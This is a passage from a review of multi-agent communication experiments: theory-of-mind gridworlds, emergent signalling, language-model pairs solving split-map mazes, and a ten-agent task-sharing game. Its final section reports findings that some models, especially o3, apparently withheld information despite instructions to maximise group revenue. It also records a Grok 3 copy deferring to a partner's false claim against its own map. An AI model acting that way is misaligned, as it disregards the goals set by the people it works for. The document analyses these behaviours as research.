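| No memory | 0% | 0% | 74% | 43% |

In the zeroth-order scene, red has to choose between two motionless agents. It should go to the top right if it remembers having heard a certain piece, and otherwise to the left. The oracle received the full record of who had what, so a failure of memory can't explain why it went to the wrong agent in every trial. Sclar and colleagues explain that it had learned a reasonable but second-best policy of walking to an agent that would earn it some reward, rather than to the one that would earn it the most. The scene therefore mostly tests something other than memory. One of the nine runs with the estimated table did solve the scene perfectly,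 which accounts for about half of that method's 23 per cent.

The scene for first and second order is similar, except that red should go right only if it assumes that two agents on the left, whom it can't hear, have been playing well. The greedy table did best, at 25 per cent, as one would expect, since the greedy method has this assumption built in. On the 12 by 12 grid, no type of agent passed either scene, and many never reached anybody.

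Sclar and colleagues point to a further problem with these scenes. The other agents were frozen, but during training they had moved. Red may have wrongly inferred that an agent standing still expected to gain nothing from a meeting, and stayed away for that reason.

Success rates were far higher in the pure second-order scene, which includes a moving agent, blue. Blue is heading for an agent in the bottom left corner. That agent has nothing to offer red, but blue does, so red should also head for the bottom left to meet blue there. A single move in another direction counts as a failure. Trained agents succeeded in about 75 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent for the best of the untrained agents. Sclar and colleagues suspect that red treated blue's movement as feedback.

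The agents without memory succeeded in 74 per cent of trials, even though by Sclar and colleagues' definition they have no theory of mind, not even of the zeroth order. They may have just been approaching an agent that moved. So the scene may call for second-order reasoning in principle, but an agent can pass it without any.

The probabilistic scene is nearly the same as the earlier example, in which an agent brings two pieces to a listener that already has one of them. Agents with the greedy table succeeded least often (29 per cent), which fits the earlier prediction that a wrong guess would make such an agent leave too early. That prediction doesn't explain why agents with the conservative table also did worse than those with a plain recurrent memory. Agents with the estimated table were the fastest when they succeeded, taking just under three turns, or 1.89 times the ideal 1.5. Untrained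 agents took five to seven times the ideal.

### No known reruns

Nobody seems to have published a rerun or an extension of SymmToM since 2022, with or without language models. *Code for Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* still consists of a single upload. Later works such as *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* and *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* cite the environment but don't run experiments in it.

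Sclar and colleagues proposed extending the work by replacing the numbered pieces with restricted natural language and by letting people play. They guessed that people would settle on something like the script, because keeping track of everyone's knowledge is tedious. The results come from small networks, with two layers of 64 units each, so they provide very little evidence about what a current language model would do in the same game.

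### How agents invent signals

In SymmToM, the designers fixed the meaning of every message, so saying piece 3 delivers piece 3. In many other gridworlds the messages are arbitrary symbols, and the agents have to settle on meanings while they learn the task. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) describes an early example, in which a speaker's utterances guide a listener as it moves and paints among coloured objects on a 5 by 5 grid.

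*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) describes the simplest case, a goal-signalling gridworld. A speaker sees which cell is the goal but can't move. A listener can move and sees its own position, but not the goal. The pair loses one point each turn and gains one when the listener reaches the goal.

At first the speaker's symbols are random and the listener wanders. Suppose the speaker happens to send symbol 7 when the goal is in the top right corner, and the listener happens to walk there quickly. Both do better than usual, so training makes both choices slightly more likely. As the speaker sends 7 for that corner more often, the listener benefits more from going there on hearing 7, which in turn makes 7 a better choice for the speaker. Eventually 7 works as a name for the corner, though another run might settle on a different symbol, such as 12.

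A symbol could stand for a location or a direction. A speaker that sees only the goal needs a separate symbol for each of the 25 cells in a 5 by 5 grid for the listener to always take the shortest route. If the speaker could also see the listener and speak every turn, it would need only four symbols, one for each direction.

An outsider can partly work out such a code by watching. Suppose that on a 4 by 4 grid a listener hears 7, then reaches the goal by going right, right and up. If it took a shortest path, the goal must be in one of the two right columns and above the bottom row, which leaves six cells. In another episode, a listener hears 7 and reaches the goal by going left, up and up. This goal must be in the first three columns and the top two rows. Only two cells satisfy both conditions, and a few more episodes would show which one 7 stands for.

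Cope and McBurney trained a network to make inferences of this sort on a 5 by 5 grid, without showing it the goal or the listener's position. It identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, was off by one step on another 12, and was off by two steps on the remaining one. The researchers had assigned a message to each goal themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easy it would be to interpret a code that agents had invented.

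### Signals need a reason

The symbol 7 example depends on the speaker sharing in the reward. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) tests a speaker that gets no reward. On a 4 by 4 grid, agent B earns a point for digging in the right cell. Agent A sees which cell is right and can send one of 20 symbols per turn, but it never earns anything. When A learned its messages from reward in the ordinary way, useful signals did not develop. Because A's reward was always zero, no symbol worked out better for it than any other, so its messages stayed uninformative.

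Yoshida and Taniguchi fixed this by training the messages on a different objective. Each agent i maximises

E[log P(xᵢ | m)] − KL(Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ))

where xᵢ is what the agent observes, mᵢ is its own message and m is the set of everyone's messages. Q is the rule by which the agent chooses its message. The first term is high when the agent's network can reconstruct its observation from the messages. The second is a penalty that grows as the choice of message departs from a fixed default, here an even chance for each symbol. So A learns to describe what it sees whether or not this pays, and B learns from reward what to do with the description.

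This worked, and B did worse again when Yoshida and Taniguchi replaced the trained messages with random ones. In a simpler game that rewarded the agents only if both chose correctly, messages trained with ordinary rewards also succeeded, though more slowly. SymmToM avoids the problem because its speakers earn points too.

### Observations or plans?

An agent that can send messages could describe what it sees or what it is about to do. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), messages about observations tell the listener about parts of the world it can't see, while messages about intentions make the sender easier to predict.

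*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) reports a very large advantage for agents that communicate plans. Two agents had to end up on two different goal cells within 200 steps, and each could see only two cells in any direction. One type of agent sent a single bit per turn and had to learn how to use it. The other used a learned model of the world to predict its own next three steps, then compressed the predicted path into a message of eight symbols.

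| Agents | 10 by 10 grid | 15 by 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Learned one-bit signal | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Plan message | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Despite the title, neither type of agent sent raw observations, so the experiment didn't really compare plans with percepts. The plan message could also carry much more information, with eight symbols from an alphabet of eight giving it 24 bits, against one bit for the other message. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, however. When Hill and colleagues gave the one-bit agents more symbols or longer messages, nearly all of them failed to learn anything, presumably because there were too many possible codes to search with so little feedback. It is unclear whether the listener benefited from the plan itself. The imagined path starts from a summary of what the agent currently sees, and training shaped the message only through reward,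 so the message may have carried observations too.

The score of 0.0 per cent for agents without messages is also odd, because two agents could usually succeed without communicating. Each agent sees two cells in each direction, so it could survey the 10 by 10 board in two passes, well within 200 steps, and settle on the first unoccupied goal it found. Hill and colleagues take the score to show that the task requires communication, but the agents probably failed because the task was hard to learn. If so, the imagined paths may have helped partly by making learning easier.

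Hill and colleagues also tried a version in which the agents had to communicate because each could see only its partner's goal, but the one-bit agents failed to learn it.

Better evidence for plans comes from path-finding, where many agents must cross a grid without colliding. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that meet in a corridor too narrow for both. Either may go first, but if each decides independently with even odds, half the time they both wait or both advance. Both agents already know everything that matters about the corridor, but each still needs to know what the other is going to do.

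In Vyaltsev and colleagues' system, each agent starts with a random intention. It sends this intention to its neighbours, revises it based on theirs, and repeats the exchange several times before moving. The pair in the corridor chose compatible moves 94.8 per cent of the time after four rounds and 99.9 per cent after twelve.

In the study by Vyaltsev and colleagues, each agent's messages contained its current intention and a set of learned features, which could in principle describe anything. In mazes with many agents, removing the features did little harm, but removing the intention sharply lowered the success rate. Repeating only the first, random intention was about as bad as sending none. The researchers made these changes after training and didn't retrain the agents, so the results show what these agents had learned to rely on. Agents trained from the start without intentions might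 have found another way to succeed.

All of this concerns tasks in which the main difficulty is that agents get in each other's way. In the goal-signalling gridworld, the speaker's plan would be useless to the listener, because the speaker doesn't move and the listener needs a fact about the goal.

### Coordinating without a shared meaning

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Successful Misunderstandings* that two agents that always succeed by means of a signal often understand it differently. Their game has no grid. A sender sees a red or a green light and sends a signal, and a receiver in another room opens or closes a switch. One action is right for each colour, but the agents don't know which. Both receive +1 if the receiver chooses the right action and −1 if it doesn't. The sender never sees what the receiver did, and the agents take turns in the two roles.

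Suppose the right answers are to open for red and close for green, and consider this arrangement between agents A and B:

- A sends x for red and y for green. On hearing x, B opens the switch, and on hearing y, it closes it.
- B sends y for red and x for green. On hearing y, A opens the switch, and on hearing x, it closes it.

Every round succeeds, even though A uses x to mean red when it speaks and takes x to mean green when it listens. If A heard its own message, it would do the wrong thing.

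Kondylidis and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of agents for 10,000 rounds each, and by the end practically all of the pairs coordinated perfectly. Given the same signal, the sender would nearly always have chosen the same action as the receiver in about 40 per cent of the pairs and almost never in another 40 per cent, yet the two groups earned identical rewards.

Pairs with a shared code and pairs with a misunderstanding began to perform differently when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 rounds, groups whose original pair had a shared code had recovered fully, but most of the others had not, and the average reward was still only 0.80 (success in 90 per cent of rounds). The newcomer learns one meaning for each signal, so it can't interpret both agents correctly if x means red from A and green from B.

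The same reasoning shows why groups of three that learn together from the start avoid the problem. C can succeed with both A and B only if A and B use x for the same colour. Likewise, A needs B and C to agree, and B needs A and C to agree. So all three must use x for the same colour, and each must interpret x the same way it uses it. In the experiment, such groups ended up with misunderstandings in only 2 per cent of rounds, and a fourth agent could join without trouble. But when two of the three agents never played each other, misunderstandings were as common as in groups of two.

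Kondylidis and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case in which the only observations the agents share are the signal and the reward. On a grid, a speaker can often watch where its listener goes, which should make such mismatches easier to notice. The goal-signalling gridworld can't reveal them because its speaker never has to listen.

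## Can two language models solve a maze when each sees part of the map?

In 2025, many language models could solve a small maze alone but failed when two copies of the same model each saw half of the map. GPT-5, the strongest model of the time, was an exception.

Researchers can test language models by explaining the rules in a prompt, without the long training that the agents in the previous section went through. The models already share a language, can read a map drawn in keyboard characters, and have general knowledge about teamwork. Models from different developers can also work together without having been trained as a team. But language models lack shared conventions for the particular task, such as whether a pair of coordinates starts with the row or the column.

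### A bomb game in text

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test, a text game in which three agents search five connected rooms for five bombs. Each bomb has one to three coloured phases, which the agents must cut in the right order. Wire cutters come in three colours, and each agent carries two. An agent sees only its own room and its teammates' locations, but it can message both teammates every round. The team has 30 rounds and earns 10 points per phase, up to 90.

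After each action, the researchers also asked the agent whether a teammate knew the result (first order) or whether the teammate knew that the agent knew it (second order). Human annotators judged the answers.

| Team | Points | Rounds | First order correct | Second order correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 42% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with written beliefs | 90 | 12.3 | 80% | 69% |
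| Trained by reinforcement learning | 90 | 11.0 | – | – |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | – | – |

With no training on the game, GPT-4 nearly matched agents that had trained for 45 million steps, but only when the prompt told it to keep written notes on the state of the game. ChatGPT scored little better than agents acting at random, which averaged 38 points.

The notes covered the agent's own beliefs about rooms and bombs, not its teammates' beliefs, so in SymmToM's terms they were a zeroth-order memory. They more than halved the number of rounds. The agents needed them because their prompts kept only the previous two rounds of play. Without notes, GPT-4 more often tried to enter rooms it couldn't reach or searched for bombs that the team had already defused. Such errors could spread to teammates' beliefs, as when Alpha announced that it was going to Room 8, which it couldn't reach from where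 it was, and its teammates had reason to think it would soon know what was there.

Li and colleagues ran only three trials per team. They also didn't test one language model working alone with all the tools and information, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4's slowness came from poor teamwork and how much from poor planning.

### One maze, two maps

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models from ten developers on 6-by-6 mazes in which about 30 per cent of the cells were walls. They gave each of two agents a copy of the same maze with about half the cells hidden. Together, the two copies showed the whole maze.

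The agents then talked in ordinary language for up to 50 turns. Each move was one cell and counted only once both agents had agreed to it. Stepping into a wall ended the game. Nobody told the agents how to describe cells or who should lead. Afterwards, another model (GPT-4.1) extracted the agreed moves from the conversation. A program then checked them against the real maze under many possible coordinate systems and used the most favourable reading.

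Every model faced the maze in three ways:

- alone, with one complete map;
- alone, with the two incomplete maps;
- with a copy of itself, each holding one incomplete map.

A drop in performance from the first condition to the second shows that the model has trouble combining two maps. A drop from the second to the third shows how much performance is lost when two agents must combine the maps through conversation. The second condition serves as the solo baseline for the third because the partner is a copy of the model, with the same maze skill.

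However, the solo and paired tests differed in more than how much of the map each model saw. A solo model planned its whole route at once and could review it before submitting, while a pair had to agree on each move separately and keep track of its position over typically 20 to 40 messages. Davidson and colleagues show that the conversations were short enough for the models to handle and rarely ran out of turns, but some pairs may still have failed because of trouble moving step by step rather than trouble sharing information. Giving both agents the complete map would have tested this.

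### A small maze by hand

The conference version of the study, by Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), contains a 4 by 4 example. In it, @ marks the start, * the goal, a dot a path, # a wall and ? a hidden cell.

```
Full maze     Agent A       Agent B
@ . . .       @ . ? ?       @ ? . .
. # . #       ? ? . #       . # ? ?
. . . #       . . ? ?       ? ? . #
# # . *       # ? . *       ? # ? *
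```

Cells are written as (row, column), counting from the top left. The start is (1,1) and the goal is (4,4). Agent A cannot see seven cells: (1,3), (1,4), (2,1), (2,2), (3,3), (3,4) and (4,2). Agent B sees those seven but not the other seven.

One of the two shortest routes goes right, right, down, down, down, right. A can see that (1,2), (2,3) and (4,3) are open, and B can see that (1,3) and (3,3) are open. To confirm this route, A needs two facts from B, and B needs three from A.

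The simplest solution is for A to send its whole map in the first message. B then plans the route using both maps and sends back the plan and its own map. Neither agent has to work out what the other lacks, because messages can be as long as the agents like. The maze therefore requires less theory of mind than SymmToM, where an agent can say only one piece of information per turn. It mainly tests whether the agents think to share their maps and whether they understand the descriptions the same way.

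Suppose A gives the row first, B assumes that the column comes first, and neither mentions it. The start (1,1) and goal (4,4) don't reveal the mismatch, because they refer to the same cells in either order. A reports that (4,3) is open. B takes this to mean column 4, row 3, where its own map shows a wall, and replies that (4,3) is blocked.

If A defers to B, it then wrongly treats the cell directly to the left of the goal, the only way in, as a wall. The two can still reach (3,3), but there A rejects the move down because of the imaginary wall, and B rejects the move right because of the real one. They are stuck two moves from the goal, although each cell they needed was visible to one of them from the start. A cell can't be both open and blocked, so A should have taken the contradiction as a clue and asked which number was the row.

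Davidson and colleagues recorded a similar exchange between two copies of Grok 3. One proposed moving right to (1,2), which was open. The other had swapped the coordinates and objected that (1,2) was a wall. The first apologised and accepted the objection, even though its own map showed a path. They then agreed to move down, where the wall actually was.

### Alone and in pairs

With one complete map, about half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze, and most of the others got at least partway through. About a third did significantly worse with two incomplete maps. Nearly all of them did even worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves.

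Davidson and colleagues mostly report a score for partial progress. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the pair ends *b* steps from the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. The stuck pair in the small maze would get (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67. The table shows why the share of solved mazes is also useful.

| Two copies of | Progress score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84% |
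| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

In the clearest case, GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, as o3 could, but pairs of GPT-4.1 mini solved 1 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent for pairs of o3. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, had especially large drops in performance when paired. Size alone doesn't explain these drops, since Grok 3 mini, which is reportedly not distilled, did far better than the larger Grok 3.

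Part of the measured gap is an artefact. GPT-5's few failures came from a way of writing coordinates (such as "r1c2") that the checking program didn't recognise, so GPT-5 had practically no gap at this size. It also lost very little on 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 grids. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the instructions didn't forbid but the program counted as a failure. Cohere's Command models sometimes used the phrase that ends the game before they had finished. Davidson and colleagues consider such cases too rare to account for the overall gap.

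The prompt may also have contributed. It told the agents that the game was timed, that a leaderboard would show the results and that they should hurry. The solo models got the same instruction, but it seems to hurt pairs more, because they do best when they first exchange a few messages to compare maps.

### Who speaks first

When a strong model worked with a weak one, the pair usually did better if the strong model sent the first message. The table gives the share of mazes solved, with margins of error of 5 to 14 percentage points for the mixed pairs.

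| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger first | Weaker first | Two copies of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 31% | 1% |
| Grok 3 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 65% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | 33% | 19% | 5% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 48% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 36% | 4% |

All of these pairs did better than two copies of the weaker model but worse than two copies of the stronger one. Davidson and colleagues find this surprising because the stronger agent can veto any bad move. But the stronger agent may not recognize a bad move if its partner hasn't described the relevant cells.

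The opening messages may explain why order matters. When o3 started, it wrote out its whole map with coordinates, explained that the row number came first, and asked for the cells it couldn't see. When GPT-4.1 mini started, it described the cells next to the starting position and suggested a move. If o3 was replying, it tended to copy this style and discuss the next step or two instead of the whole map.

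The stronger solver isn't always the better partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short messages, which worked well with a copy of itself but less well with the weaker Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is weaker than Pro but writes longer messages, solved 53 per cent of mazes with Flash-Lite when Flash went first. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 23 per cent with a copy of itself, but 75 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Flash went first.

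Davidson and colleagues then replaced one of the agents partway through the conversation, a method they call relay inference. In one version, o3 wrote only the first message, and two copies of a weak model continued the conversation. This closed much of the performance gap between the weak pair and a pair that included o3 throughout. In the reverse version, two weak models started and o3 took over from one of them. It struggled to rescue the conversation once the weak models had exchanged four messages.

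The study's explanation is that o3's opening sets up a clear coordinate system for the others to follow. But an opening like the one quoted above also gives the weak partner half of the map. The partner then has both halves, much as it did when working alone, and no longer needs to ask for anything. A simple program that sends the first agent's map in a fixed format might help just as much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

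### How much depends on a common description?

Psychologists call the process by which people make sure they understand each other *grounding*. To test whether grounding explained the results, Davidson and colleagues had language models label about 2,600 conversations from 53 pairings. The labels recorded whether the agents had agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps, and combined them, and how early they had done so. The researchers used these labels to compute a grounding score between 0 and 1.

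Across the 53 pairings, this score correlated at 0.69 with progress through the maze. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged a progress score of 0.75, and those that planned only locally averaged 0.47. Planning ahead was associated with better results only if the agents had also grounded their descriptions, which makes sense because a long plan through unknown cells is risky. The analysis controlled for model strength only in three broad classes, so some of the correlation may reflect stronger models doing better on both measures.

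Disagreements were also common, occurring in about half of the conversations, but they weren't always a bad sign. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash said that its map showed a wall at (2,2). Grok 3 mini had kept track of what Flash could see, and replied that the map Flash had sent earlier showed a path there. Flash then corrected itself. Weak models that started a conversation seemed to disagree less often, probably because they were more compliant.

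Results from another task suggest that good messages are not enough. In *CRAFT* (2026), several agents with partial information send messages to complete a joint task, and language models grade the messages. The frontier models scored higher than the others on describing space (0.83 against 0.66) and on modelling other minds (0.64 against 0.50), yet their teams made less progress (0.39 against 0.53). In the maze, each model has only one partner, and a complete, clear map solves most of the problem. With several senders, a team may fail to combine the messages even when each one is good.

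### Sending probabilities instead of sentences

The follow-up *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, October 2026) replaces free conversation with very short messages. Each agent sends either its preferred next move or four probabilities, one for each direction.

A two-fact example from the study, given here with a new maze and new figures, shows why the numbers can help. Suppose going right leads to two passages, and either one reaches the goal if it is open. Agent A sees whether the first is open, and agent B sees whether the second is. If both are blocked, the correct move is down. Both are blocked in 22 per cent of mazes, and each of the other three combinations occurs in 26 per cent.

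If A sees an open passage, right is certainly the correct move. If A sees a blocked one, right is still correct with probability 26/(26 + 22), or 54 per cent. So A says "right" in both cases, and B learns nothing. B reasons the same way, and the pair goes right even when both passages are blocked. If A instead sends the probability that right is correct, B can infer from the number whether A's passage is open (100 per cent) or blocked (54 per cent), and so always knows the correct move.

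Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for longer chains of facts. Under certain assumptions, agents that share exact probabilities pass on one more fact per round until they reach the answer that someone with all the information would give, while agents that name only a move get stuck after the first fact.

The method works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. In a conversation, an agent's probabilities should also be calibrated after it takes its partner's last message into account, because it might be too confident or might just drift towards whatever its partner said.

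To correct such errors, the researchers trained a small network on 100 mazes with known solutions. The network takes the probabilities a model has just stated and the partner's previous message, and outputs corrected probabilities, which go to the partner in place of the originals. The language model doesn't change.

The agents exchanged four messages before each step, then took the move to which the last speaker gave the highest probability. One wrong move ended the attempt. On 30 new mazes, with ten attempts at each, uncorrected probabilities did no better than plain moves for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1 mini. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the success rate for all four models.

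This narrows the gap, but most of it remains. The corrected pairs still performed far worse than small networks that Shi and colleagues had trained specifically to predict the next move in such mazes. GPT-5.4 nano alone solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes when it had the complete map.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with communication. The start was always in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right. This rule worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4 nano, but the correction did slightly better for GPT-5 after several rounds, so in that case it had learned something beyond the rule.

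The correction takes little compute to run, but it needs solved examples of the same kind of maze, so it loses the advantage of testing models without further training. The exchange takes more compute, because the shortest possible route between the corners has ten steps and a complete maze therefore takes at least 40 model responses. Getting probabilities by asking the model the same question ten times and counting its answers raises that minimum to 400. The trained correction did as well as this method for GPT-4.1 mini and better for GPT-5.4 nano, with a tenth of the responses.

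Shi and colleagues also tried passing on each agent's full written response, and success fell almost to zero. They conclude that more information doesn't necessarily help. They tested only GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano in this way, so the conclusion may not hold for stronger models. In the original study, two copies of GPT-5 solved 97 per cent of mazes by talking freely. Those agents could also reread the whole conversation, while the agents in the follow-up received only their partner's latest response.

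### Which results are out of date?

The bomb-game scores come from two models from March 2023, and the short memory that made written notes so valuable is no longer typical. The maze scores, the effect of speaking first and the relay results come from models available in 2025. GPT-5 had nearly mastered the standard 6 by 6 maze, so that maze is probably too easy to tell the strongest current models apart. The follow-up added two newer models, but both were small versions of GPT-5.4. Neither maze study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

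The more recent *TeamGym* (October 2026) supports the broader finding. It compares a single agent that has all the important facts with a team whose members each have some of them. Success fell substantially in all four domains when the facts were divided, though the size of the drop varied by model. It fell further when team members first had to find their facts in longer source material.

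## Do agents share what they know when sharing is free?

In SymmToM and the maze, an agent that shares a fact also helps itself, so neither test can show whether it would share when only another agent benefits. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with language models by removing the grid and keeping the private facts. They told the agents to cooperate and made sharing free, yet teams of some models completed less than a fifth as many tasks as a simple script. They conclude that several capable models deliberately withheld information. Their results give some support for this in the case of OpenAI's o3, and much less for the other models.

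### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Ten agents, all running on the same language model, work in a fictional company. The company's 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data" or "Department 3 budget", are split among them. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four pieces drawn at random from the 100. Once an agent holds all four, it can submit the task, and a new one replaces it.

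An episode lasts 20 rounds. In each round the agents take turns in random order. During its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces, post public messages and submit tasks as often as it likes, all for free.

The agents hardly need theory of mind, because a public directory lists who holds each piece of information and each request specifies exactly what the asking agent lacks. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. The remaining test is whether agents ask (a skill in its own right), answer and submit.

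### Why withholding gains nothing

Each task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Agent i's own revenue and the group's revenue are

Rᵢ = $10,000 × (number of tasks that i submits)

W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀

The prompt tells every agent to maximise the overall revenue, W, and to cooperate with the others to achieve this.

Suppose B needs only the Q4 sales data to finish a task, and A has it. If A sends the data, B's revenue and the group's total both rise by $10,000, while A's own revenue stays the same. If A refuses, nobody earns anything. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent, while one that followed the instruction to maximise the group's revenue would send the data. Yadav and colleagues call this difference between what the agents are told to maximise and what they individually earn the *instruction–utility gap*. The situation differs from a prisoner's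 dilemma, in which a player earns more by betraying the other.

An agent can also send a piece with a false value. This halves what the recipient earns from the task but does not change what the sender earns, so a selfish agent would again be indifferent.

Sending a piece of information neither helps nor hurts the sender directly, but an agent might still earn more by withholding it if this persuaded others to serve it first. Withholding would also improve the agent's rank on the board in the prompt, which lists every agent's revenue, because it keeps a rival's revenue down. Neither motive fits the instruction, which mentions only total revenue, but a model trained on a lot of text about business could still consider both.

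### Where the ceiling comes from

The script requests every missing piece from every listed holder, answers every request truthfully and submits tasks as soon as they are ready. An agent requests the pieces in one round and submits the task in the next. It chooses all its actions for a turn at once, so it can't request pieces for a new task until the round after it submits. An agent therefore finishes two tasks every two rounds, or 2 × 10 = 20 in an episode, and ten agents finish 200. In general, N agents with L open tasks each finish N × L × ⌊T/2⌋ tasks in T rounds.

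Yadav and colleagues measured 204 tasks for the script and used that number as the performance ceiling. The small excess occurs because copies spread during the episode, so agents need fewer pieces from others.

The calculation assumes that every reply arrives before the asker's next turn. This is true for the script, where requests and replies are automatic, but agents that reply in their own turns will often be late. If A asks B for a piece after B has acted, B can't answer until the next round, and A may act before B in that round. The chance that both happen is ½ × ½ = ¼ for each holder. A new task usually requires three or four pieces from others, so for about half of all tasks at least one piece arrives late, and the task takes three rounds instead of two. By this rough estimate, ten perfectly cooperative agents would finish about 155 tasks, or somewhat more once copies have spread.

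The published scores fit the estimate. In 20-round episodes where ten agents did both the asking and the answering, no model averaged more than 166 tasks under any instructions, and three models came within ten tasks of that. When the program took over either the asking or the answering, the best teams finished about 200. A realistic ceiling for the models is probably nearer 80 per cent of the official one, although Yadav and colleagues describe the script as playing under the same rules as the models.

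### Eight models

The researchers ran each model five times, and the table below gives the averages. A response rate above 100 per cent means that agents also sent pieces nobody had asked for.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Response rate | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
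| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79 per cent may be close to the best score the turn order allows. GPT-4.1 mini, at the low end, answered more than three quarters of its requests and still finished only about one task per agent in 20 rounds, so withholding information can't be its main problem.

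The last column is meant to show the percentage of ready tasks, those for which an agent had all four pieces, that the agent submitted. The figures for the weakest models are too low to fit that definition. Ten agents have only 20 open tasks between them, so at most 20 ready tasks can be left unsubmitted at the end. A GPT-4.1 mini team that submitted 12 tasks would therefore score at least 37 per cent, not the reported 11. The measure probably counts a ready task again for each turn the agent fails to submit it. Under either definition, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini often had all the pieces for a task and didn't submit it.

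### Does capability predict cooperation?

Yadav and colleagues compared these scores with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.71), and they concluded that capability does not predict cooperation.

With eight models, however, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so more capable models may generally cooperate much better, or much worse. The comparison of o3 with o3-mini is firmer evidence that greater capability doesn't guarantee a better team. Both models come from OpenAI and received identical instructions, but o3-mini, the weaker model, completed three times as many tasks, a difference far larger than the variation between runs.

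Studies with larger samples give different results depending on what they measure. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, and also rated capability by Arena scores. More capable agents increased the total value the parties created, but also took more of it from weaker partners. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes 41 open-weight models playing games from behavioural economics. Size and capability explained only part of the differences in how the models cooperated. Both studies include games in which the players' interests partly conflict, so they don't show what happens when helping is free.

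*AsymPuzl*, by Cadet, Koh and Chin, tested sharing in a small task much closer to the maze. Each of two agents had part of the information about a puzzle, and capable models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 reliably solved it by exchanging what they saw. Each agent needed the exchange to finish its own work, but when ten agents have separate tasks, answering a request helps with another agent's task and competes for attention with the agent's own.

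### Automating one half of the exchange

Agents could score low because they didn't ask, didn't answer or didn't submit. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent all the necessary requests every round, and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the agents wrote their own requests, and the program answered every one truthfully. The figures are percentages of the ceiling.

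| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

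When the program answered every request, o3 came close to the ceiling, so it could read the directory, ask the right agents and submit the results. When the program made the requests instead, o3 did no better than before. The failure therefore seems to occur after o3 receives a request and before the other agent has the piece.
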